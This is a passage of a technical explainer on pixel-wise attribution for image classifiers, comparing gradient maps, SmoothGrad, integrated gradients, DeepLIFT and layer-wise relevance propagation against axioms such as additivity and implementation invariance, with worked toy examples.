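# Sensitivity and attribution in pixel-wise explanations: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and the additivity requirement

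## What a gradient map shows and what it misses

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs one number for each class it has learned, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". It predicts the class with the highest number. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters learned from labelled examples, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a particular picture got a particular number. People often use a heatmap instead, which is a second picture of the same size in which the colour or brightness of each pixel represents that pixel's importance to the number.

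A pixel's "importance" can mean either how much the model's output would change if the pixel changed slightly, or how much of the output is due to the pixel. The simplest heatmaps plot derivatives, which measure the first. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), published between 2015 and 2017, instead divide the output among the pixels so that the parts add up to the whole. Their designers had specific objections to derivatives, some better founded than others.

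### Pixels, scores and derivatives

A neural network receives a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list x = (x1, …, xN) of N = 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue intensities at each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a learned constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

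The score, S(x), is the single number that a heatmap is supposed to explain, usually the logit of one class, before the softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because they wanted to concentrate on the class in question, and a class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Many later papers have also used the logit.

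Their starting point for heatmaps was a linear classifier, S(x) = w1·x1 + … + wN·xN + b, in which the size of each weight wi shows how strongly the score depends on pixel i. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it well near any given picture x0 (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xi at x0. Together they form the gradient, which a computer obtains in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule from the score to the pixels. At each ReLU, the pass multiplies by 1 if the neuron's input was positive and by 0 if it was negative, which causes many of the problems described below.

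Simonyan and colleagues got one value per position by taking the absolute value of each derivative and keeping the largest of the three colour channels. They then tested whether the resulting maps could be used to locate objects. From each map they took the strongest pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the weakest as a sample of the background's, let a segmentation algorithm cut out the object, and drew a box around it. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge this gave a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, although their network had been trained only on class labels, not object locations. So the gradient carries information about where the object is. The test is coarse, since the segmentation step contributed much of the result, and a map that agrees with where a person sees the object may still disagree with what the network relied on.

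Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gives clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs. They suggested that this is because brightening the pixels of a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a bright background may lower it. In MNIST, handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign is informative and worth keeping.

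### Sensitivity and attribution

The gap between responding to a pixel and owing something to it shows up even in a linear model with two inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a formula that predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

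The derivatives are 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, so an extra dollar yields nearly ten times as much in the second investment as in the first, whatever the investor already owns. Suppose the investor has put in x1 = 100,000 dollars and x2 = 1,000 dollars, and wants to know how much each investment contributed to the final capital of 115,000. The first contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints 1,000 for the second contribution, but its total requires 10,000.) x1 therefore ranks first by contribution even though x2 ranks first by derivative, and both rankings are correct.

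A sensitivity map is a heatmap of the score's partial derivatives, or of a smoothed version of them, which correspond to the investor's 1.05 and 10. The pixel values in an attribution map are meant to be shares of the score, like the 105,000 and the 10,000. In the investment example, each share is a derivative multiplied by the value of the input. Applying the same calculation to a network, xi · ∂S/∂xi for every pixel, is called gradient × input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, gives this product a natural interpretation as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

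Splitting a total into shares requires a baseline, a reference input for which the total would be absent. Zero is the baseline here, but others are possible. If the same investor is compared with someone who put 90,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, the two contributions to the difference become almost equal, at 10,500 and 10,000. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attribution needs a baseline just as ordinary blame does, because we hold something responsible for an outcome by comparing that outcome with what would have happened without it. They propose a black image as the baseline for object recognition. A sensitivity map needs no baseline, because it compares the picture only with slightly altered versions of itself.

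*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) divides explanation methods into three groups. Gradients show how a small change to the input affects the score. Signal methods, such as DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, try to isolate the input patterns that activated neurons in the network's higher layers. Both of these methods alter the backward pass to drop negative values at every ReLU. Attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, decompose the output into contributions from the individual inputs. The paper distinguishes them from gradients by their "insistence on *completeness*", the requirement that the contributions sum (approximately) to the output. It also classes gradient × input as an attribution method, although in a deep network its values often do not sum to the output.

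The literature uses the terms for these distinctions inconsistently. Simonyan and colleagues called their derivative maps "saliency maps", while Kindermans and colleagues use "saliency methods" for all three of their groups. Smilkov and colleagues call all the maps "sensitivity maps", including those from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the name Sensitivity to an axiom that sensitivity maps violate. *Robust Explainability*, a survey by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), notes that authors treat attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms, but it also puts the adding-up requirement under the heading "sensitivity".

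"Local" and "global" are also ambiguous. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes around the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. By their definition, a map of shares for one photograph is a global attribution. In the more usual sense, which Nielsen and colleagues follow, any explanation of a single decision is local, and a global explanation covers the whole model. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* avoids both words and uses the terms "gradient-only" and "path-attribution" methods instead.

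### Saturation

In the investment example the derivatives, whatever else one thinks of them, were at least non-zero. In a network they can vanish for exactly the inputs that produced the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the main DeepLIFT paper, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand:

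y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

When both inputs are 0, the ReLU's input and output are both 1, so y = 0. As x1 + x2 increases, y increases at the same rate until the sum reaches 1. Beyond that, the ReLU's input is negative and its output is 0, so y stays at 1 however large the inputs become. For non-negative inputs, y is the smaller of 1 and x1 + x2.

The score is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so x1 and x2 must together account for a difference of 1. But at (1, 1) the ReLU receives −1, so the backward pass multiplies by zero and both derivatives are 0. Gradient × input is then 1 × 0 = 0 for each pixel. Setting one pixel to zero and rerunning the network, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, avoids derivatives but also gives zero. At (0, 1) the sum is 1, so y is still 1, and by symmetry the same holds at (1, 0). The score falls only when both pixels are removed together.

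Single-pixel removal fails on the two-pixel network because either input alone is enough for the full score, so removing one changes nothing. This shows that the problem is not limited to derivatives. Something similar may well happen in photographs, where one patch of fur can be as good as another for recognising a dog. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, in which the score rises from 0 to 1 but the derivative at the input is 0. The gradient therefore violates their Sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero value for a feature when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their scores differ. The removal method handles this example correctly, finding a drop of 1. The two-pixel network is a harder test for any proposed fix because both methods fail on it.

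The zero gradient at (1, 1) is still correct, because a small change to either pixel leaves y unchanged. This is called saturation, which means the score has stopped responding to a feature that helped produce it. A sensitivity map of a saturated network accurately shows how the score responds to small changes, but it is useless for explaining how the network produced that score. Sundararajan and colleagues think that, in practice, this makes gradient maps tend to highlight irrelevant features, and they show a photograph of a fireboat as an example. That is plausible, since other pixels will dominate the map where the decisive ones have flat derivatives, but one photograph chosen by the inventors of a rival method is not much evidence of how often this happens.

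### Jumps at thresholds

Shrikumar and colleagues raise another difficulty, which comes from biases. For a single neuron y = ReLU(x − 10), the output and derivative are both zero below x = 10. Just above the threshold, at x = 10 + ε for a tiny ε, the output is only ε, but the derivative is 1.

The output has hardly moved, yet the derivative has gone from its minimum to its maximum. Gradient × input jumps even further, giving x a value of 0 on one side of the threshold and 10 + ε on the other, for an output of ε. The contributions add up to the output only if the bias is also credited with −10, which a pixel map has no place to show. A deep network contains many such thresholds, and two photographs that look identical to a person may fall on opposite sides of one.

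### Noise

Thousands of ReLUs switch on and off as the input varies, so one would expect the gradient to be erratic. Gradient maps do look erratic, typically with bright pixels roughly concentrated on the object and others scattered everywhere else. Smilkov and colleagues took an image that the network classified correctly and moved from it in a straight line towards a copy with random noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives of the score with respect to a single pixel's colour values swung sharply, even when measured as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient.

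"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" conjectures that the scatter in a gradient map reflects "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", since training rewards a network for correct classifications and does nothing to keep its derivatives smooth. The paper also leaves open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to how the network decides, and that the map is faithful to a process that looks senseless to people. A noisy map is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

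Some theoretical support for the conjecture comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), a paper on why very deep networks are hard to train. They built toy networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in a network with one hidden layer, where the plot resembled Brownian motion, but with 24 layers the plot was hard to distinguish from white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

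Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that in fully connected networks, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the neuron in question and the output. Each input activates about half the neurons in a layer, and any two inputs activate about a quarter in common. The gradient is a sum over all the active paths from the neuron to the output, so each additional layer halves the fraction of one input's paths that the other input shares. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of activations, the correlation in these networks falls only as 1/√L, and Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that a 100-layer residual network with one further rescaling would keep a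 typical correlation of 0.7.

It is uncertain how far this applies to heatmaps. The analysis covers randomly initialised networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They studied the signals that drive learning and did not examine sensitivity maps. Their work does show that a stack of ReLU layers produces noise-like gradients before any training, so noise in a map need not reflect what the network bases its output on.

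### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point is unreliable because it fluctuates, an obvious remedy is to average it over nearby points. Smilkov and colleagues proposed exactly this under the name SmoothGrad. One makes n copies of the picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, computes the gradient map of every copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂x evaluated at x + noise

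Smilkov et al. recommend a σ between 10% and 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the SmoothGrad maps to be consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on objects against a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. They made these comparisons by eye because there was no ground truth, and they acknowledge that the sharpening could have causes other than the one they propose, such as noise affecting textures differently.

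SmoothGrad averages the derivatives of the score at points around x, which is the same as taking the derivative of the average score around x. A SmoothGrad map therefore still shows how a slightly blurred version of the score responds to a small change in the input, and does not divide the score into shares for each pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as a little less local than the plain gradient.

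Blurring removes the jump in the first toy network's gradient but does little about saturation in the second. For the threshold neuron y = ReLU(x − 10), the smoothed derivative rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x passes 10, and equals one half at x = 10. In the saturating example at (1, 1), a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if the noise lowers x1 + x2 from 2 to below 1. Even with σ = 0.2, the upper end of the recommended range, this happens in about two of every ten thousand copies, so averaging fifty copies will almost always give zero for both pixels, as the plain gradient did.

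Adding noise can also push a pixel that is already white past the maximum brightness, so many of the noisy copies contain values that no real image could have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, puts their proportion as high as 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to produce fewer of them. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) mentions two later relatives, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which also add noise to reduce the noise in the maps.

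One can apply the same averaging to any gradient-based map, and Smilkov and colleagues did so with integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Kindermans and colleagues found that the smoothed map inherits the properties of the underlying method. In one test, they added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's biases to compensate. Methods whose maps changed without smoothing also changed with smoothing.

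### The logits are not unique

So far we have assumed that the logit is the right quantity to differentiate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) question this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Suppose a classifier has logits f1(x), …, fC(x), and we add the same arbitrary function g(x) to each. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. The probabilities are unchanged for every image, and so is the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fi to ∇fi + ∇g, where g is arbitrary.

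For instance, let g be 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel. The new network classifies every picture exactly as the old one did, but the map for each class now has a large value in its top-left corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made a similar change to VGG19, an image network. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture contained, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities did not change. The paper focuses on gradient-based methods but notes that many of its considerations extend to LRP and DeepLIFT, as one would expect, because any division of a partly arbitrary logit into shares is also partly arbitrary.

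The algebra is undisputed, but it is still unclear whether it matters for networks that no one has tampered with. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could in principle produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients, because the loss does not determine g. Yet gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable objects, which Srinivas and Fleuret regard as the real puzzle.

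They suggest that logits also act as a rough model of what images look like. exp(fi(x)) can be read as proportional to the probability density of image x among the images of class i. On that reading, the logit gradient points towards pictures more typical of the class, which need not be pictures that are easier for the classifier to distinguish from other classes. To test the idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was standard (78.01% accuracy), one had an added training term that improves the implicit image model (72.20%), one had a term that damages it (74.87%), and one had a plain penalty on large gradients (76.60%). They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how well the networks kept their accuracy, assuming that a good map can identify pixels that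 do not matter.

The networks with the improved image model and with the gradient penalty did best, and the network with the damaged model did worst. More surprisingly, the order stayed the same when all four sets of gradients were used to choose pixels for the standard network. Gradients from the improved and the penalised networks explained the standard network better than its own gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret take this as support for their hypothesis, and it does suggest that logit gradients reflect something about images in general as well as one network's decisions. The result could also mean that the standard network's gradients were simply noisier, which made their ranking of pixels worse. This explanation remains plausible because the plain gradient penalty also did well, although nobody designed it with image models in mind.

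Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation if they can, but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Differentiating the probability or the loss removes g, the arbitrary function that can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. But when the network is very confident, these derivatives saturate close to zero, and noise can drown them out. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient by any amount while barely changing its values. Explaining the difference between two classes' logits also cancels g, but it only explains why the network favours one class over the other, such as gazelle over impala.

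There is no settled convention on whether to differentiate logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two and found that the results of gradient-based methods vary considerably with this choice. It also found that logits gave better localisation, both for these methods and for methods that integrate gradients. A published heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two its makers differentiated.

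### Where derivatives are the right tool

Many of these objections don't apply when the question is how changing pixels would affect the score. Simonyan and colleagues described their map as an indication of which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", and the gradient is the most direct way to find them. Ancona and colleagues give the standard application as adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, that make a network misclassify it. Suppose an attacker may alter each pixel value by at most δ. To first order, the score falls fastest if the attacker moves every pixel value by δ against the sign of its derivative, and it then falls by δ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With 150,528 values to adjust, a very small δ can be enough. Multiplying the derivatives by the pixel values first would mislead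 the attacker, who can alter a black pixel as easily as a white one.

Noise in a gradient map is not a defect for this purpose either, because the attacker wants the network's actual derivatives at that picture, even if they form no sensible pattern. The arbitrary function g still matters, because raising or lowering all the logits together changes no prediction. An attacker therefore does better to differentiate the loss or a difference between logits. Saturation is useful to the attacker because, in the saturating example at (1, 1), the zero gradient correctly shows that no small change to the pixels will lower y. To lower it, the attacker would have to reduce the sum of the two inputs by more than 1.

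## The requirement that pixel scores add up to the prediction

If an attribution map divides the score among the pixels, the most obvious thing to ask of it is that the shares add up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP and began with this condition. They consider a classifier that answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. Its output f(x) is positive for yes and negative for no. For an input of V numbers, they look for values R1, …, RV such that

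f(x) ≈ R1 + R2 + … + RV

A positive Rd means that pixel d is evidence for a cat, and a negative Rd means that it is evidence against one. The classifier is undecided where f(x0) = 0. Bach and colleagues call this the state of maximal uncertainty and measure every contribution relative to it, so the pixel scores account for how far the classifier's output is from zero. The same scheme works for a classifier that outputs a probability, after subtracting 0.5 from its output.

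The sum is only approximate because one of the two methods, Taylor decomposition, is an approximation. It uses a picture x0 close to x with f(x0) = 0, and scores each pixel by multiplying the derivative of f with respect to that pixel at x0 by the pixel's value in x minus its value in x0. In general, these scores add up to exactly f(x) only if f is linear, which is why x0 should be close to x. LRP doesn't use the Taylor expansion and is designed to give an exact sum.

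### One requirement, several names

LRP starts by giving the output neuron a relevance of f(x). It divides this among the neurons in the layer below and repeats the process layer by layer down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues require the relevances in every layer to add up to f(x). They compare this requirement to a conservation law, and LRP researchers usually call it conservation.

For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues call the requirement summation-to-delta, where delta is the difference between the scores of the input x and the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues call the same equation completeness:

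sum of the pixel values = S(x) − S(x′)

Game theorists call this requirement efficiency. In a cooperative game, any group of players can form a coalition, and every coalition has a value. A rule for dividing value among the players is efficient if their shares add up to the value of the coalition that includes everyone. A picture can be treated as such a game, with pixels as the players. To find a coalition's value, we keep the real values of its pixels, set all other pixels to their baseline values, and subtract the baseline's score from the score of the resulting picture. The coalition of all pixels then has the value S(x) − S(x′). Ancona and colleagues treat completeness, summation-to-delta and efficiency as a single property. Additivity is a convenient common name for it, although game theorists use that word for the linearity axiom defined below.

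Conservation differs from the other versions because it divides the whole score, including any part that was there before the picture contributed anything. A linear classifier with three pixels shows the difference:

f(x) = 3 + 6·x1 − 3·x2 − x3

At x = (1, 1, 1) the score is 5. A black picture scores 3, and the difference of 2 is the sum of the products 6, −3 and −1. Dividing the whole score among the pixels means dividing the bias of 3 as well. Bach and colleagues spread it evenly, adding b/V to each product, where b is the bias and V is the number of inputs. Here that adds 1 to each, so the shares become 7, −2 and 0. They add up to 5, but the third pixel, which lowered the score by 1, now looks neutral. With 150,528 inputs, an even share of one bias would be negligible, but a deep network usually has a bias at most of its neurons.

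The two versions also differ in how they depend on the zero point. In a yes-or-no classifier, a score of zero means indecision, but a logit of zero in a softmax classifier does not. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, yet pixel scores that add up to the whole logit would then have to total 10 more. The constant cancels if the scores add up to the difference from a baseline instead, though an added function that varies with the picture generally does not.

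If the baseline scores zero, the two totals are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend such a baseline because the values can then be read as parts of the score itself, and they report that a black image scores close to zero. But they define the score as a number between 0 and 1, like a probability. If the score is a logit instead, a black image's score can be far from zero.

### What additivity is good for

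Sundararajan and colleagues regard additivity as a stronger form of the Sensitivity axiom, which gradients violate in saturated networks. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, they argue, that feature must receive the whole difference in score, so its attribution cannot be zero. This argument also assumes that unchanged features receive nothing. A rule that always gives the whole difference to the top-left pixel is additive, but it gives zero to the bottom-right pixel even when only that pixel differs from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists this assumption as a separate axiom called missingness. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy it because both multiply by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, which is zero for an unchanged pixel.

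The argument also fails if the shares add up to the whole score. For f(x) = 3 − 3x, the score is 3 at the baseline x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. Conservation then requires the only feature to have a relevance of 0 at x = 1, although it lowered the score from 3 to 0. Bach and colleagues could reply that the classifier is undecided at x = 1, so there is nothing to explain.

Additivity also puts each feature's contribution in the same unit as the prediction score. Unlike derivatives, these contributions can be summed over any group of features and reported as a percentage of the score. For example, one can add the contributions of a pixel's red, green and blue values without changing the total. Sundararajan and colleagues add up contributions by group for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Its inputs describe single atoms and pairs of atoms. For one molecule,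 bonded pairs contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%, so the single atoms must account for the remaining 57%.

Additivity matters most when people use the model's output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer may want to know how many dollars of the premium each fact accounts for. Additivity matters less for an image classifier whose users look only at the top label, since they have no particular use for each pixel's share of the logit.

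A third benefit is that the total of the pixel scores shows whether integrated gradients were computed with enough steps, since the computation replaces an integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%. They advise developers to compare the total with S(x) − S(x′) and add steps if the two disagree. This comparison can detect numerical error but not a mistake that moves credit from one pixel to another, and a method that is additive by design will pass it however poor its explanations are.

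### Why a correct sum is not enough

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, additivity is one equation with 150,528 unknowns. Conservation adds an equation for every layer, but also a new set of unknowns. Bach and colleagues point out that a division satisfying all these equations need not be unique or meaningful, and they give a counterexample for linear classifiers. Each input receives a fraction of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution:

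Rd = f(x) · |contribution of d| / (sum of all the absolute contributions)

In the three-pixel classifier above, the contributions are 6, −3 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 10. Dividing the score of 5 in proportion to these absolute values gives 3, 1.5 and 0.5. These shares add up to the score, but the second and third pixels, which lowered it, appear as evidence for the class.

The result is worse when the score is negative. If the bias is −7 instead of 3, the pixels' contributions don't change, but the score is −5 and the shares become −3, −1.5 and −0.5. The first pixel, the only one that raised the score, now looks like the strongest evidence against the class. Under this rule, every share has the same sign as the prediction (or is zero), which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems. Their alternative adds b/V to each contribution, which gives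 about 3.67, −5.33 and −3.33 here, so the first pixel's score stays positive.

Bach and colleagues also suggest an optional ordering constraint. When a neuron has positive relevance and its inputs push it up overall, an input that pushes it up more should receive at least as large a share of the relevance as one that pushes it up less. This is sensible but would not exclude the counterexample, where larger positive contributions already get larger shares. They acknowledge that LRP as they define it is a set of constraints, and that different algorithms that satisfy them can produce different maps.

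### Axioms that narrow the choice

Sarpong and Commey trace the axioms in this field to cooperative game theory and to the paper on integrated gradients, and list the conservation rules of LRP and DeepLIFT as a further group. They also include axioms about stability, such as continuity, which requires the map not to jump when the picture changes slightly. There is much duplication in their list of seventeen. Five entries (efficiency, local accuracy, completeness, layer-wise conservation and summation-to-delta) are versions of additivity, while symmetry, dummy and linearity each appear once in the language of games and once in the language of networks. Apart from additivity, five axioms do most of the work in comparing the methods:

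- The Sensitivity axiom, or Sensitivity(a): if only one feature differs from the baseline and the scores differ, it gets a non-zero value.
- Dummy, or Sensitivity(b): if the score does not depend on a feature at all, that feature gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same score for every possible input, they get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a network's score is a·f1 + b·f2, where f1 and f2 are the scores of two other networks, its attributions are a times those of f1 plus b times those of f2.
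- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Linearity is the axiom that rules out Bach and colleagues' counterexample. At the input (1, 1), the absolute-value rule gives 6 to x1 in the network 6·x1 and −3 to x2 in the network −3·x2. Linearity requires the same scores in the combined network 6·x1 − 3·x2. But the rule divides that network's output of 3 in proportion to 6 and 3, so it gives 2 to x1 and 1 to x2.

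For a linear classifier, only one attribution satisfies linearity, dummy and additivity (to the difference from a baseline). The classifier is a sum of terms that each depend on a single pixel, plus a constant. The dummy axiom gives the other pixels nothing from a pixel's term, so additivity gives that pixel all of it. Each pixel's score is then its weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline, and no pixel receives any of the bias. Bach and colleagues spread the bias evenly across the pixels, which they prefer to their counterexample, but this breaks the dummy axiom because a pixel with a weight of zero still receives b/V.

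Symmetry also helps determine the scores in the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Swapping the inputs never changes y, both inputs have the same value, and y is 1 higher than at the baseline. A method that satisfies additivity and symmetry must therefore give each input a score of one half, whereas gradient × input gives both zero.

Implementation invariance is the most debatable of the five. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by noting that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so different parameter values can produce the same function. The random starting point of training may determine which values the network ends up with, and they think the explanation shouldn't depend on that. Their argument is convincing if the goal is to explain the function from pictures to scores. Bach and colleagues, however, wanted LRP to reflect the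 signals that neurons pass to each other during classification. Two networks can reach the same score through different signals, and someone who wants to know how a particular network works might reasonably expect two different maps.

Rejecting implementation invariance also means giving up linearity or dummy, because those two axioms together imply it. Suppose a method gives different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Subtracting one network's score from the other's gives a combined network that outputs zero for every picture. No pixel affects its score, so by the dummy axiom every attribution should be zero. By linearity, however, the attributions should equal the difference between the two original sets, which is not zero.

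### How the methods compare

Sarpong and Commey's survey centres on a matrix of methods and axioms, with a short justification for each method. Several entries need correction or qualification, as explained after the table below. The DeepLIFT column refers to the original Rescale rule, and the LRP column to versions that leave no relevance in the biases.

| Axiom | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP |
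|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | No | Only in special cases, such as linear models and ReLU networks without biases | Yes, to the difference | Yes, to the difference, unless the network multiplies activations together | Yes, to the whole score |
| Sensitivity axiom | No | Only in the same special cases | Yes | Yes, wherever it is additive | Not in general |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the feature's effects cancel inside the network | Not if they cancel, nor if biases are spread evenly |
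| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linearity | Yes, if the signs are kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the network's wiring is symmetric too | Only if the wiring is symmetric too |

The entries for gradient × input assume a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey say the method satisfies additivity only when the model is linear, but this is too strict. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input gives the same values as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, which satisfies additivity. The matrix also lists both gradient methods as failing symmetry, but they satisfy it under Sarpong and Commey's own definition, because a function that treats two inputs alike has equal derivatives with respect to those inputs whenever their values are equal.

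Integrated gradients has the fewest failures in the table, as expected, since Sundararajan and colleagues chose the axioms and designed the method to satisfy them. The guarantees apply to the exact integral and require a function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this requirement.

The survey is inconsistent about whether DeepLIFT and LRP satisfy implementation invariance. One table lists both as satisfying it under their standard rules, while the main matrix lists it as conditional. Sundararajan and colleagues show that neither method satisfies it in general, using two small networks that compute the same function but receive different attributions from both methods. This failure also undermines the matrix's unconditional "yes" for DeepLIFT on the dummy axiom. DeepLIFT is linear, so by the subtraction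 argument above it must give non-zero values to some features that have no effect on the score.

Symmetry fails for a similar reason. Suppose we feed x1 into one of the two networks and x2 into the other, give both the same third input, and add their outputs. Swapping x1 and x2 doesn't change the sum, but DeepLIFT can give them different values because they pass through differently built networks.

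Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's additivity fails in networks that multiply activations together, such as gated recurrent networks. They give ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2) as a minimal example. This matters less for ordinary convolutional image classifiers, which mostly add and rescale activations.

LRP is the hardest method to place because its properties depend on how it treats biases. The matrix lists it as additive without conditions. But in ε-LRP, the version Ancona and colleagues analyse, each neuron's bias receives a share of the neuron's relevance, and that share never reaches a pixel. They proved that in a ReLU network ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, so the gradient × input column applies to it. It is implementation invariant, but it gives both pixels zero in the saturating example, where the score is 1. If the biases' relevance is passed on to the inputs, the pixel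 scores add up to the prediction again, but the method is no longer implementation invariant.

Even then, the relevances add up to the whole score. Sarpong and Commey write that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all divide the difference from a baseline, but they also define conservation as the relevances adding up to f(x). As for linearity, some LRP rules amplify positive contributions relative to negative ones, so a contribution's share depends on which others are present, much as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample.

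### What the axioms leave open

The axioms in the table don't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. With baseline (0, 0), additivity and symmetry give each feature one half. With baseline (1, 0), the difference in score is still 1, but x1 has not changed, so x2 receives all of it. Both attributions are correct for their respective baselines.

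Sarpong and Commey organise the field by five choices, including the baseline and the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Methods that move gradually from the baseline to the input need a path between them, and methods that alter the input at random need a distribution of alterations. LRP and DeepLIFT need a rule for passing a quantity back through the layers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind, and that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the network only to the extent that they make the same choices. They therefore ask authors to report, among other things, the score they explained, the baseline, the path or sampling scheme, and the axioms the method satisfies.

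## Integrated gradients

The gradient fails in the saturating example because it is measured at (1, 1), where the score has stopped rising, and so misses the rise at smaller values of x1 and x2. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to satisfy their axioms, therefore averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this path consists of copies of the photograph at every brightness from 0% to 100%.

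In general, the picture at stage α is x′ + α(x − x′), which equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The attribution of pixel i is

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average derivative of the score with respect to pixel i along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Gradient × input uses the derivative at the input instead. For a linear classifier with a zero baseline, the two methods agree because the derivative is the same everywhere.

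### Why the values add up

Let h(α) be the score of the picture at stage α. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, each pixel changes by (xi − x′i)·dα, and by the chain rule the score changes at the rate

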